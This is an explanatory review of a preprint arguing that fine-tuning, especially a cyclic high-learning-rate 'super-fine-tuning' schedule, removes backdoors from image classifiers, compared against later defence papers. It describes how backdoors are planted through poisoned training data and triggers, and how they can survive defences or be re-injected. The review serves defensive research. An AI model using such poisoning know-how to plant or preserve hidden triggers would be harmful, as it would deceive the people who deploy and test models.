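# Yang Zhang's argument that fine-tuning is enough to remove backdoors from machine learning models

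## What did Zhang and his co-authors claim about backdoors?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Researchers have proposed many defences for image classifiers, some of them elaborate and slow to run. In December 2022, Sha, He and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that most of this complexity was unnecessary, because further training on clean data removes the backdoor if the learning rate is suitable.

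Yang Zhang, the paper's last author, is tenured faculty at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and works on the privacy, safety and security of machine learning. He lists the paper among his publications as a preprint, with no conference or journal.

### How a backdoor works

The classic example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues trained a network to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures to its training data of stop signs with a yellow square on them, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled these as speed-limit signs. The trained network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. Gu and colleagues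 also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, which sets off the backdoor. The 90.3% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The 89.3% is the clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker needs a high clean accuracy as well as a high ASR, because a customer who tests the model on clean pictures will reject it if it performs badly. In symbols, a backdoored classifier f gives an ordinary image x its proper class, f(x) = c, but when someone applies the trigger t, it gives the attacker's chosen class, f(t(x)) = cₜ, whatever the picture shows.

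The poisoning rate is the share of training data the attacker has altered. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner, Gu and colleagues found that a rate of 10% was enough.

Gu and colleagues described how a victim could end up with a backdoored model, either by paying an untrustworthy company to do the training or by downloading a ready-made model and adapting it. To test the second route, they retrained the American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, so part of the backdoor survived the clean retraining. However, the retraining replaced only the last three layers and left the earlier layers unchanged, where they had found neurons that responded to the trigger.

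Adapting a model in this way is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The learning rate sets how far each step moves them. Engineers usually fine-tune at a low rate because they expect the existing weights to be close to good ones already, but Zhang and his co-authors challenge this practice.

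### The view the paper opposed

Earlier researchers had already tried fine-tuning as a defence against backdoors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three published attacks. One made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. Another made a speech recogniser return the wrong digit when a certain noise accompanied the voice, and the third used a Post-it note to make a traffic-sign detector err. Fine-tuning on clean data completely removed the sunglasses backdoor, but it only weakened the speech backdoor and barely affected the traffic-sign one.

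Their explanation is that a trigger activates neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight according to its effect on the model's error. A dormant neuron's weights don't affect the error on clean data, so fine-tuning leaves them as the attacker set them. Liu and colleagues therefore removed ("pruned") the neurons that clean data activated least, then fine-tuned the rest. They called the combination fine-pruning.

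One of their own results doesn't fit this account well. They also built a more sophisticated attack that puts the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs do activate. If dormancy were the only obstacle, plain fine-tuning should have worked against this attack. It did in the face recogniser, but in the speech recogniser the attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning, more often than the ordinary attack did.

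Three years later, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, compared defences against six attacks, giving each defence clean data equal to 5% of the training set. In their own method, they first fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network, which becomes the "teacher". They then train the original network, the "student", on the same clean pictures to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise where in a picture a layer's neurons respond most strongly. The training loss is the ordinary classification error plus β times the sum of the differences between the two networks' maps, where β sets how strongly those differences are penalised.

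The table gives the ASR that each group measured, in per cent, under three conditions.

| Backdoor | Tested by | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | The group's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, face recognition | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise pattern, speech recognition | Liu and colleagues | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Post-it, traffic signs | Liu and colleagues | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
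| Small checkerboard (BadNets) | Li and colleagues | 100 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Computed patch (Trojan) | Li and colleagues | 100 | 71.8 | 19.6 |
| Pattern blended over the picture (Blend) | Li and colleagues | 100 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| Patch and noise, labels left correct (clean-label) | Li and colleagues | 99.2 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | Li and colleagues | 99.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Reflection (Refool) | Li and colleagues | 95.2 | 14.4 | 3.2 |

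Both groups found fine-tuning unreliable. It nearly eliminated some backdoors but left others working most of the time, and a defender who does not know which attack was used cannot tell which outcome to expect. Across their six attacks, Li and colleagues measured an average ASR of 37% after fine-tuning and 7% after their own method, with about the same loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning improved a good deal with 20% of the clean data instead of 5%, but still trailed their method by about ten percentage points.

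The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Li and colleagues chose a separate β for each attack. In their tests, the older remedy, fine-pruning, left an average ASR of 67%, worse than fine-tuning alone. They suspected this was because the last layer of their small network had too few neurons to separate harmful ones from useful ones.

### Three scenarios and a well-supplied defender

Sha and colleagues reopened the question by asking how people actually come to use someone else's model. They distinguish three scenarios.

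In the encoder-based scenario, the user downloads an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and builds a classifier on top. The attack they study, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to give every picture with the trigger nearly the same numbers as one target picture, so a classifier that relies on those numbers has the backdoor too. Sha and colleagues point out that users commonly train both the encoder and the classifier, whereas such attacks normally assume that the user will freeze the encoder and train only the classifier.

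In the transfer-based scenario, the user downloads a trained classifier, replaces its last layer with one that fits their task, and trains the result on their own pictures. The attacker cannot know in advance what the new classes will be, so they can hope at most that the model will assign all pictures with the trigger to the same class, whichever it is.

In the standalone scenario, the user gets a finished classifier and would normally deploy it unchanged. The user may have found the model on the internet or sent data to a company that trained it. Sha and colleagues consider this the hardest case, and note that most earlier claims that fine-tuning is weak came from experiments of this type.

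They describe fine-tuning as a "zero-cost" defence in the encoder-based and transfer-based scenarios. The user has to fine-tune anyway to get a working classifier, so removing the backdoor takes no extra computation. This holds only if the user trains all the weights. Someone who freezes the encoder to save time, or who retrains only the final layers as in the Swedish road-sign experiment, does not get the defence. In the standalone scenario fine-tuning is an extra step, though Sha and colleagues argue that it takes little computation.

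In all three scenarios, the defender has full access to the model's weights and can change them, which rules out anyone who only sends queries to a model on another company's servers. The defender also has a clean dataset but limited computing power. When users adapt a model to their own task, the clean dataset is the data for that task. The assumption is much stronger in the standalone scenario, where the defender in the main experiments fine-tunes on a clean version of the entire original training set.

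Sha and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the training set is usually public, or that the user supplied it to the company. Both cases are realistic when the party who trained the model did the poisoning. If the attacker corrupted the public dataset, the user's copy contains the poisoned pictures too, and the assumption fails. A user with a complete and clean training set could also train a new model from scratch, but fine-tuning is meant to require less training. The backdoored classifiers in these experiments took 200 epochs (passes through the training data) to train, and the aim is to clean them in a handful.

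### The super-fine-tuning schedule

Sha and colleagues use two kinds of fine-tuning, both of which adjust all the weights. Conventional fine-tuning keeps the learning rate of the original training, which was 0.001 for the transfer-based and standalone classifiers. They propose this method for the encoder-based scenario. For the transfer-based and standalone scenarios, they devised super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises to a high value and falls again.

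Every step of either procedure applies the same update rule:

x ← x − ε∇f(x)

Here x stands for the model's weights (no longer for a picture), f for the loss, and ε for the learning rate. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a lower loss. Super-fine-tuning leaves this rule alone and changes only ε from step to step:

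1. Start at a low base rate.
2. Raise the rate in a straight line to a first, high peak, then lower it in a straight line to the base.
3. Repeat the rise and fall for about ten epochs.
4. For the remaining epochs, go on rising and falling from the same base, but to a much lower peak.

Sha and colleagues alternate between high and low learning rates because they expect high rates to make the model forget the trigger and low rates to preserve its accuracy on ordinary pictures. A constant high rate would also make the model forget the trigger, but it would reduce that accuracy. They add the low-peaked phase to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its training examples.

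They used a base learning rate of 0.0003, a first peak of 0.1 and a later peak of 0.001. The first peak is a hundred times the conventional rate, and the later peak equals it. They also set the "number of iterations" to 500, where an iteration is one update of the weights, but did not say clearly what the 500 measures. It most naturally means one full cycle, up and down. On that reading, the rate rises from 0.0003 to about 0.05 at step 125 and 0.1 at step 250, then falls to about 0.05 at step 375 and 0.0003 at step 500.

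With batches of 256 images from a training set of 50,000, one epoch takes about 196 steps. A cycle lasts about two and a half epochs, so the ten epochs of the high-peaked phase contain nearly four cycles. The learning rate reaches about 0.078 by the end of the first epoch.

The 500 could also be a "stepsize" as defined in *Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017), the work that inspired the method. A stepsize is the number of iterations in either the rise or the fall of the learning rate, so a cycle contains two. If the 500 is a stepsize, the rate is about 0.039 at the end of the first epoch, first peaks at step 500, and goes through just under two cycles in the ten epochs. Someone trying to reproduce the results would need to know which reading is right, but on either one the model spends most of its first epoch at many times the conventional rate.

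Smith and Topin were looking for a way to train networks quickly, not to remove backdoors. They found that raising the learning rate to an unusually large value and then lowering it could speed up training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a 56-layer network trained this way reached 92.4% accuracy after 10,000 iterations, while the usual schedule needed about 80,000 to reach 91.2%. Their method uses a single cycle and then lets the rate shrink far below its starting value, whereas Sha and colleagues adopted the rise and fall but repeat the cycle.

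The idea of using such a schedule against backdoors had also appeared some months earlier. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied how many updates a backdoor survives when a classifier's owner regularly updates it with fresh, clean data. When they raised a constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, the backdoor did not survive even one update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. When the rate instead rose to 0.5 and fell again within each update, one update was usually enough to remove the backdoor, and accuracy stayed at 91%. Sha and colleagues do not cite this work, and they present their own as the first demonstration that carefully designed fine-tuning is enough.

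Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also offer a proof for a simplified case. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, then enough fine-tuning on clean data brings the weights arbitrarily close to those of a model that never saw the poison. The proof makes the general idea plausible, but it doesn't explain what happens in deep networks, whose losses are not strongly convex. The number of steps in the proof's bound grows with the poisoning rate, whereas in the experiments, backdoors in real networks disappeared sooner beyond a certain poisoning rate.

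It also does not answer the argument from dormant neurons, which on its face implies that super-fine-tuning should fail too. If the gradient for a weight is zero, the product ε∇f(x) is zero however large ε becomes, so a high rate could only help in some other way. Large steps may change the active weights in earlier layers so much that the trigger no longer produces the pattern the dormant neurons respond to. Liu and colleagues had remarked that enough random noise in the weights must eventually destroy a backdoor, and very large steps may have a similar effect. Sha and colleagues base their claim on experiments and on the intuition about high and low rates, and do not propose a mechanism.

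The amount of training at a high learning rate may matter as much as the peak rate. Li, Lyu and colleagues, who got very uneven results from fine-tuning, also started at a rate of 0.1, the peak rate in super-fine-tuning. But they divided it by ten after only two epochs. With 5% of CIFAR-10 in batches of 64, an epoch is about 40 steps, so their model took about 80 steps at the high rate. Super-fine-tuning on the full dataset takes nearly 2,000 steps in the phase where the rate peaks at 0.1. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they gave fine-tuning very different amounts of data and training.

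### How strong the claim is

Sha and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning or super-fine-tuning is sufficient "in most cases", and they should be judged on that claim rather than on the "all you need" in their title. They claim that conventional fine-tuning of the whole model is enough for encoders. For transferred classifiers, they claim that it works against most attacks and that super-fine-tuning works better. For standalone classifiers, they agree with earlier papers that conventional fine-tuning performs poorly, but claim that super-fine-tuning succeeds with less computation than rival defences. They therefore disagree with those papers about whether a different learning rate schedule can make fine-tuning work.

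The claim is also limited to image classifiers and attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. Sha and colleagues ran BadEncoder against encoders and five other methods against classifiers, all at a poisoning rate of 10%. They treat the model's condition after removal as a separate matter, and coin "backdoor sequela" for any change that a defence causes in a model's vulnerability to other attacks. They are right to end by calling for more advanced attacks, because the designers of all six methods worked before super-fine-tuning existed and had no reason to build a backdoor that could survive it.

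## Does it work on image classifiers?

Sha and colleagues found that super-fine-tuning sharply reduced the attack success rate of every attack they tried on image classifiers, provided it had enough clean data. Later researchers found ordinary fine-tuning much less reliable, but they used less data and lower learning rates than super-fine-tuning does. Their results therefore contradict the paper less than they might seem to.

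### The original experiments

The six attacks were BadNets, BadEncoder, Blended (which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture) and three with triggers designed to be harder to detect. LF ("low frequency") uses a trigger whose frequency spectrum resembles that of an ordinary picture, because earlier triggers were easy to spot by their spectra. Input-aware generates a different trigger for every picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly.

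Sha and colleagues used five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (its 100-class counterpart), STL10 (larger pictures in ten classes), GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits). All the networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers.

BadEncoder was the easiest backdoor to remove. Sha and colleagues planted it in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and built a classifier for STL10 on top. When they trained only the classifier, the ASR was 99.8%. When they fine-tuned the whole model at the conventional rate, it fell to 12.7% in one epoch, which took about 15 seconds of GPU time. The backdoor vanished as quickly with other pairs of datasets, but not every pair tested whether fine-tuning removes it. With an encoder trained on STL10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, the ASR was already 0.2% when they trained only the classifier.

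With ten classes, an ASR of 12.7% is close to chance. A model that ignores the trigger classifies pictures by their content, and if the classes are equally common, about a tenth of the pictures belong in the attacker's chosen class anyway. Many later papers leave those pictures out, so in their results a successful defence brings the ASR near zero. Small differences between their figures and those of Sha and colleagues therefore mean little.

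In the transfer-based scenario, they adapted backdoored CIFAR-100 classifiers to CIFAR-10 or to traffic signs. Conventional fine-tuning worked against most attacks, though not always completely. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR from 94.5% to 37.8% in one epoch, but the ASR then levelled off and was still 22.1% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning cut it to 9.6% within three epochs. Super-fine-tuning also produced classifiers that were more accurate on clean data. In the Input-aware test on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after 100 epochs was 93.7%, against 89.8% with conventional fine-tuning.

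The two methods differed most in the standalone scenario. After 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of about 94%. It also greatly reduced the ASR of the other four attacks on classifiers.

Sha and colleagues then compared super-fine-tuning with six published defences. Two of these, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, are the older methods that build on fine-tuning. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures to that class, then trains the model to ignore any suspicious pattern it finds. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, and Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to train a clean model on poisoned data.

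On CIFAR-10, only Neural Cleanse and super-fine-tuning removed Blended, and Neural Cleanse failed to detect Input-aware, LF and WaNet. Anti-Backdoor Learning left BadNets with an ASR of 89.6%. Super-fine-tuning also used the least GPU time. It removed BadNets from a CIFAR-100 model in 0.147 GPU hours, while Neural Cleanse, the slowest method, needed 0.997.

This comparison is uneven because the methods used different data. Three of the six rivals start from the poisoned training data, so they can be used when no clean copy exists, whereas super-fine-tuning had a clean copy of the entire set. Later papers that used the same toolkit, BackdoorBench, gave fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation 5% of the clean data. If Sha and colleagues did the same, their method had twenty times as much clean data as its closest rivals.

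Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 after super-fine-tuning as 6.9%, 7.3% and 0.9% in different places. It reports 0.617 GPU hours for 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning, which implies about 0.019 for three epochs. Yet it gives 0.089 for three epochs of super-fine-tuning. Changing the learning rate during training adds almost no computation, so the 0.089 probably covers more than three epochs. Neither discrepancy affects the main result.

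A third inconsistency matters more. The conventional learning rate for classifiers is supposed to be 0.001, but in a separate experiment on learning rates, Sha and colleagues imply that it was 0.0001 and report that at 0.001 the model gradually forgets the trigger within 100 epochs. If the conventional runs used 0.0001, their failure against the Blended attack is weak evidence about fine-tuning at more usual rates. The same experiment gives the clearest support for the idea behind the method, because a constant rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one epoch, though it also lowered clean accuracy.

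### How much clean data does it need?

With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended to 4.4%, but with 10% it failed, leaving an ASR of 95.4%. Sha and colleagues made it work with 10% by raising the first peak of the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, for example, this lowered the ASR of Blended from 98.8% to 0.4%. But the higher peak also reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

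The failure may have come from too few training steps rather than too little data. If the schedule stayed the same, its high-peaked phase still lasted ten epochs, which is only about 200 steps on a tenth of the data. On the more likely reading of the schedule, the learning rate first peaks at step 250, so the phase would have ended before the rate reached 0.1. With 20% of the data, the phase lasts about 400 steps and includes the peak. With 10% of the data and a peak of 0.3, the rate passes 0.1 after about 80 steps. Running the 10% case for more epochs would show whether the method needs more data or only more steps, and perhaps whether a defender can avoid the loss of accuracy.

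A defender would find this failure hard to notice, because they cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, and the model that still had the backdoor was 91.9% accurate on clean pictures. They would have to choose the higher peak and accept a visibly worse model without seeing any benefit.

### Lower poisoning rates

An attacker who slips altered pictures into a public dataset may control far less of it than the 10% that Sha and colleagues used throughout. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested ordinary fine-tuning at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The defender had 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 pictures, and used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03. Fine-tuning removed the backdoors at poisoning rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at 5% and below. At 1%, the BadNets attack success rate was 100% before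 fine-tuning and 99.83% after it.

Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute for each picture and that the last layer uses to choose a class. They plotted these features for a model with the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster, and retraining only the last layer stopped the model from putting them in the attacker's class. At 1%, the pictures with the trigger were mixed in with clean pictures of that class. The last layer could not easily tell the two groups apart, and ordinary fine-tuning changed the features too little to separate them.

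To check this, they gave the last layer new random weights, froze it and trained only the earlier layers, which forced the features to change. Across eight tests at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the attack success rate averaged 15%, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%.

Feature Shift Tuning, their proposed defence, aims for the same effect at a lower cost in accuracy. It also starts with a random last layer, but then trains the whole network to minimise

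classification loss + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here w is the new weights of the last layer, w₀ is the original weights, and α is the strength of the second term. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is largest when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. Since w must keep the same length as w₀, training can reduce this term only by turning w away from w₀. The earlier layers then have to adapt their features to the new last layer.

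In 19 tests on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates of 5% or less, this method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. With only 50 clean images, it still kept the ASR below 2%. The main CIFAR-10 runs took ten epochs, or about 80 steps, and started at a learning rate of 0.01, so removing a backdoor does not always require a very high learning rate.

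### How far the weights move

The poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers saw ordinary fine-tuning fail at 10% too. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01. This removed BadNets but reduced the ASR of Blended only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the paper's preprint, they used a 5% poisoning rate and got a similar result for Blended, whose ASR fell from 94.8% to 83.6%.

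Their plot of the features also fits poorly with the account of Min and colleagues. At the 10% poisoning rate, pictures with the Blended trigger still formed a separate cluster after fine-tuning, yet the backdoor survived. The two groups used different networks and training methods, so this doesn't refute the account, but separate features are evidently not enough to make removal easy.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. The neurons most sensitive to the trigger tended to have large weights, which fine-tuning hardly changed. The model already classified the clean pictures well, so the gradients were very small, and about as small for the neurons involved in the backdoor as for the others.

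A higher learning rate can move a weight whose gradient is small but not zero, which helps answer the objection that fine-tuning cannot change dormant neurons. This mechanism for super-fine-tuning is plausible but not demonstrated, because Zhu and colleagues examined gradients only in the last convolutional layer.

Their own defence, FT-SAM, produces larger gradients without raising the learning rate. At each step, it looks for a limited change δ to the weights w that increases the loss L on clean pictures as much as possible, and it allows larger changes to larger weights. It then computes the gradient at w + δ and uses it to update w. The aim is to find weights that give a low loss even after the worst such change:

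min over w of [max over δ of L(w + δ)]

Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 2.5% after FT-SAM and 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The most direct evidence that distance matters comes from Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*. They drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and continued it beyond them:

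θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

The model at t = 0 is the backdoored one, and the model at t = 1 is the fine-tuned one. They tested four attacks and used all the clean data they had, yet at t = 1 every backdoor except BadNets still largely worked. When they continued a little past t = 1, the attack success rate dropped considerably and performance on clean pictures barely changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. This agrees well with Sha and colleagues' finding that a high learning rate is needed, since larger steps can move the weights further.

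Wei and colleagues' method, Distance-Driven Detoxification, pushes the last layer's weights as far as it can from their original values while penalising any loss above a set limit on clean pictures. It holds the overall size of those weights constant, because scaling them all up would increase the distance without changing the model's decisions. It worked about as well with 2,500 computer-generated pictures as with real ones, so a defender may not need any of the original training data.

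The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each group's own method on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean data | Tested by | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 2% | Min and colleagues | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 1% | 2% | Min and colleagues | 98.1 | 82.4 | 0.2 |
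| BadNets | 10% | 5% | Zhu and colleagues | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 10% | 5% | Zhu and colleagues | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 |
| LF | 10% | 5% | Zhu and colleagues | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| Blended | 10% | 5% | Wei and colleagues | 99.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 |
| LF | 10% | 5% | Wei and colleagues | 99.3 | 78.4 | 1.3 |

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, found a similar pattern on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. With 5% of the clean data, ordinary fine-tuning brought BadNets and Input-aware below 2% but left Blended and LF above 94%. Super-fine-tuning was also least effective against Blended and LF when it used only 10% of the data. These results are not fully independent of those in the previous two papers. Shaokui Wei is an author of all three, and the CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary fine-tuning in Lin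 and colleagues exactly match those in Wei and colleagues for every attack that both cover.

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defender to fine-tune. This attacker trains the backdoored model so that its weights lie in a flat region, where nearby weights also preserve the backdoor. Against the strongest version of this attack with the BadNets trigger, the attack success rate was 71.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 54.8% after FT-SAM, and 1.2% after Distance-Driven Detoxification.

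### A missing comparison

The later papers make a strong case that ordinary fine-tuning with little data is unreliable. Their main comparisons used 2% to 5% of the clean data and constant or starting learning rates of about 0.01 to 0.03. None of the papers tested super-fine-tuning, which has a much higher peak learning rate, so they leave open whether it would have worked on the same models.

Super-fine-tuning may not have worked as well with so little data. Min and colleagues found that the higher learning rates in their range helped slightly against Blended but reduced clean accuracy too much. Super-fine-tuning returns to a low rate in each cycle to limit the damage, but it lost accuracy at a peak rate of 0.3 even with 10% of the data. However, Feature Shift Tuning, FT-SAM and Distance-Driven Detoxification also fine-tune on clean data. Their success supports the broader idea that modified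 fine-tuning can remove backdoors from image classifiers, and suggests that changing the loss requires less data than changing the learning rate alone.

A much larger benchmark, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), did not test super-fine-tuning. It reports 122,236 experiments on 16 defences, including ordinary fine-tuning, Feature Shift Tuning and FT-SAM, with eight attacks, four network designs and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It considered only methods from leading peer-reviewed venues, which rules out preprints. The defender had at most 100 clean pictures per class, which is 2% of the training set on CIFAR-10. The smallest amount with which super-fine-tuning removed the Blended attack at its standard peak was ten times that.

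Dunnett and colleagues found that many defences' performance varied considerably between settings, and that most newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones. The near-zero ASRs that researchers report for their own methods, including super-fine-tuning, may therefore not carry over to other conditions. The most informative tests of super-fine-tuning would be to run it at a poisoning rate of 1%, and to run it with 5% of the clean data for enough steps to reach its peak.

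## What does removal leave behind in the model?

Removing a backdoor changes a model's weights, so it may also create or remove other weaknesses. Sha and colleagues called this effect the "backdoor sequela", after the medical term for a lasting effect of an illness, and wanted researchers to measure it when judging a defence.

They give no formula, but their experiments compare the same attack on two models:

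sequela = attack's success on the defended model − attack's success on a reference model

A positive number means that the defended model is more vulnerable than the reference model. Each attack has its own number, with no overall score. Sha and colleagues tested two attacks, both in the standalone scenario. For membership inference, the reference is the backdoored model before the defence. For re-injection, or planting the same backdoor again, the reference is a clean model, since the backdoored one already has the backdoor. The membership test therefore shows whether the defence changed the privacy risk, but not whether the repaired model leaks more than a model trained only on clean data.

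The term seems not to have caught on. Later papers ask similar questions under names such as "unintended interactions", "post-purification robustness" and "backdoor re-activation".

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is a way to infer whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models often respond differently, usually more confidently, to examples they were trained on. Sha and colleagues expected super-fine-tuning to make the attack easier, because training the model again on clean copies of the same pictures might make it memorise them.

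Sha and colleagues assume an attacker who can only query the model but already knows some of its training pictures. The attacker collects the model's outputs on those pictures and on an equal number from outside the training set, then trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. The researchers tested this network on other pictures, half of them from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

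On the CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor, the attack's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 56.9% after super-fine-tuning, a sequela of −4.9 percentage points. The accuracy fell in almost all the other cases too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a rival defence, had less consistent effects. It raised the attack's accuracy from 76.5% to 81.5% on a model with the Blended backdoor, but lowered it from 72.6% to 65.3% on one with the LF backdoor.

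Sha and colleagues suspect that super-fine-tuning reduces overfitting, which would leave less for the attack to detect. This fits with *SoK* (2023), in which Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed how defences against one risk affect others and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie these interactions. But Sha and colleagues did not test their guess directly by reporting the gap between the models' accuracy on training and test pictures. The variation between models also calls for caution. Before any defence, the attack was 14.7 points more accurate on the Blended model than on the BadNets one. Sha and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is three times the change from super-fine-tuning.

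Average accuracy is also a poor measure of privacy risk. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that attacks should be judged by how many members they identify with almost no false positives. If an attacker calls a record a member only when certain, is always right, and identifies a share p of the members in a balanced test, its accuracy is 0.5 + p/2. An accuracy of 56.9% could therefore mean that the attacker identifies 13.8% of the members with certainty, or that it does slightly better than guessing on every record and is never sure about any of them. Although the average fell after super-fine-tuning, some records may have become easier to identify. Sha and colleagues describe their attacker as a worst case, which is true of the attacker's knowledge, but average accuracy doesn't measure the risk to the most vulnerable records.

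Researchers still know little about such side effects in general. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring them, lists other factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as model size and dataset size, and notes that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing.

### Planting the backdoor again

In the re-injection test, the attacker can retrain the defended model and knows exactly how the original attack worked. Such an attacker could plant a backdoor in any model, so the test is more useful for detecting what the defence left behind than for assessing a realistic threat. If the defended model learns the backdoor faster than a clean model, some of the original backdoor may have survived.

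Sha and colleagues found that nearly all the defences made the backdoor easier to plant again. At a poisoning rate of 10%, BadNets returned to an attack success rate of 93.5% within two epochs on a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model, while a clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. At 1%, a clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while defended models passed that in three to six. At 0.1%, super-fine-tuned models reached 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for models defended with ABL.

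Sha and colleagues say in the abstract that super-fine-tuning leaves "limited backdoor sequela" compared with other defences. This comparison is fair, because super-fine-tuned models were never the most vulnerable to re-injection. However, they say in the conclusion that super-fine-tuning has no strong impact on either attack, which doesn't fit a fall from seven epochs to two. The 2.3% is encouraging, but they do not give the clean model's ASR at the same point, so it is unclear whether any difference remained.

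They also tested only the original trigger. If the model learned a new trigger just as quickly, the faster learning would come from a general effect of the defence rather than traces of the old backdoor.

Sha and colleagues believed nobody had measured this before. *Selective Amnesia* (2022), which came out the same month, includes a related test of its own defence, which makes a model partly forget what it learned. Its designers acknowledge that the method suppresses a backdoor without erasing every trace. They found that an attacker could revive the backdoor only by corrupting more than 4% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning.

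### Post-purification robustness

In the most thorough later study, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues brought backdoors back with much less poisoned data. They call a repaired model's ability to resist the return of its backdoor "post-purification robustness". To measure it on CIFAR-10, they retrained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, of which between one and ten had the trigger.

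The backdoors came back quickly. Across Min and Qin's settings, the average recovery in attack success rate (ASR) was about 82% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that appear to serve the backdoor, and about 85% for Feature Shift Tuning, which they had developed in earlier work.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 models with an original poisoning rate of 5%. Before retraining, every ASR was below 5%. SSBA uses a different invisible trigger for each picture, and LC leaves the labels correct.

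| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
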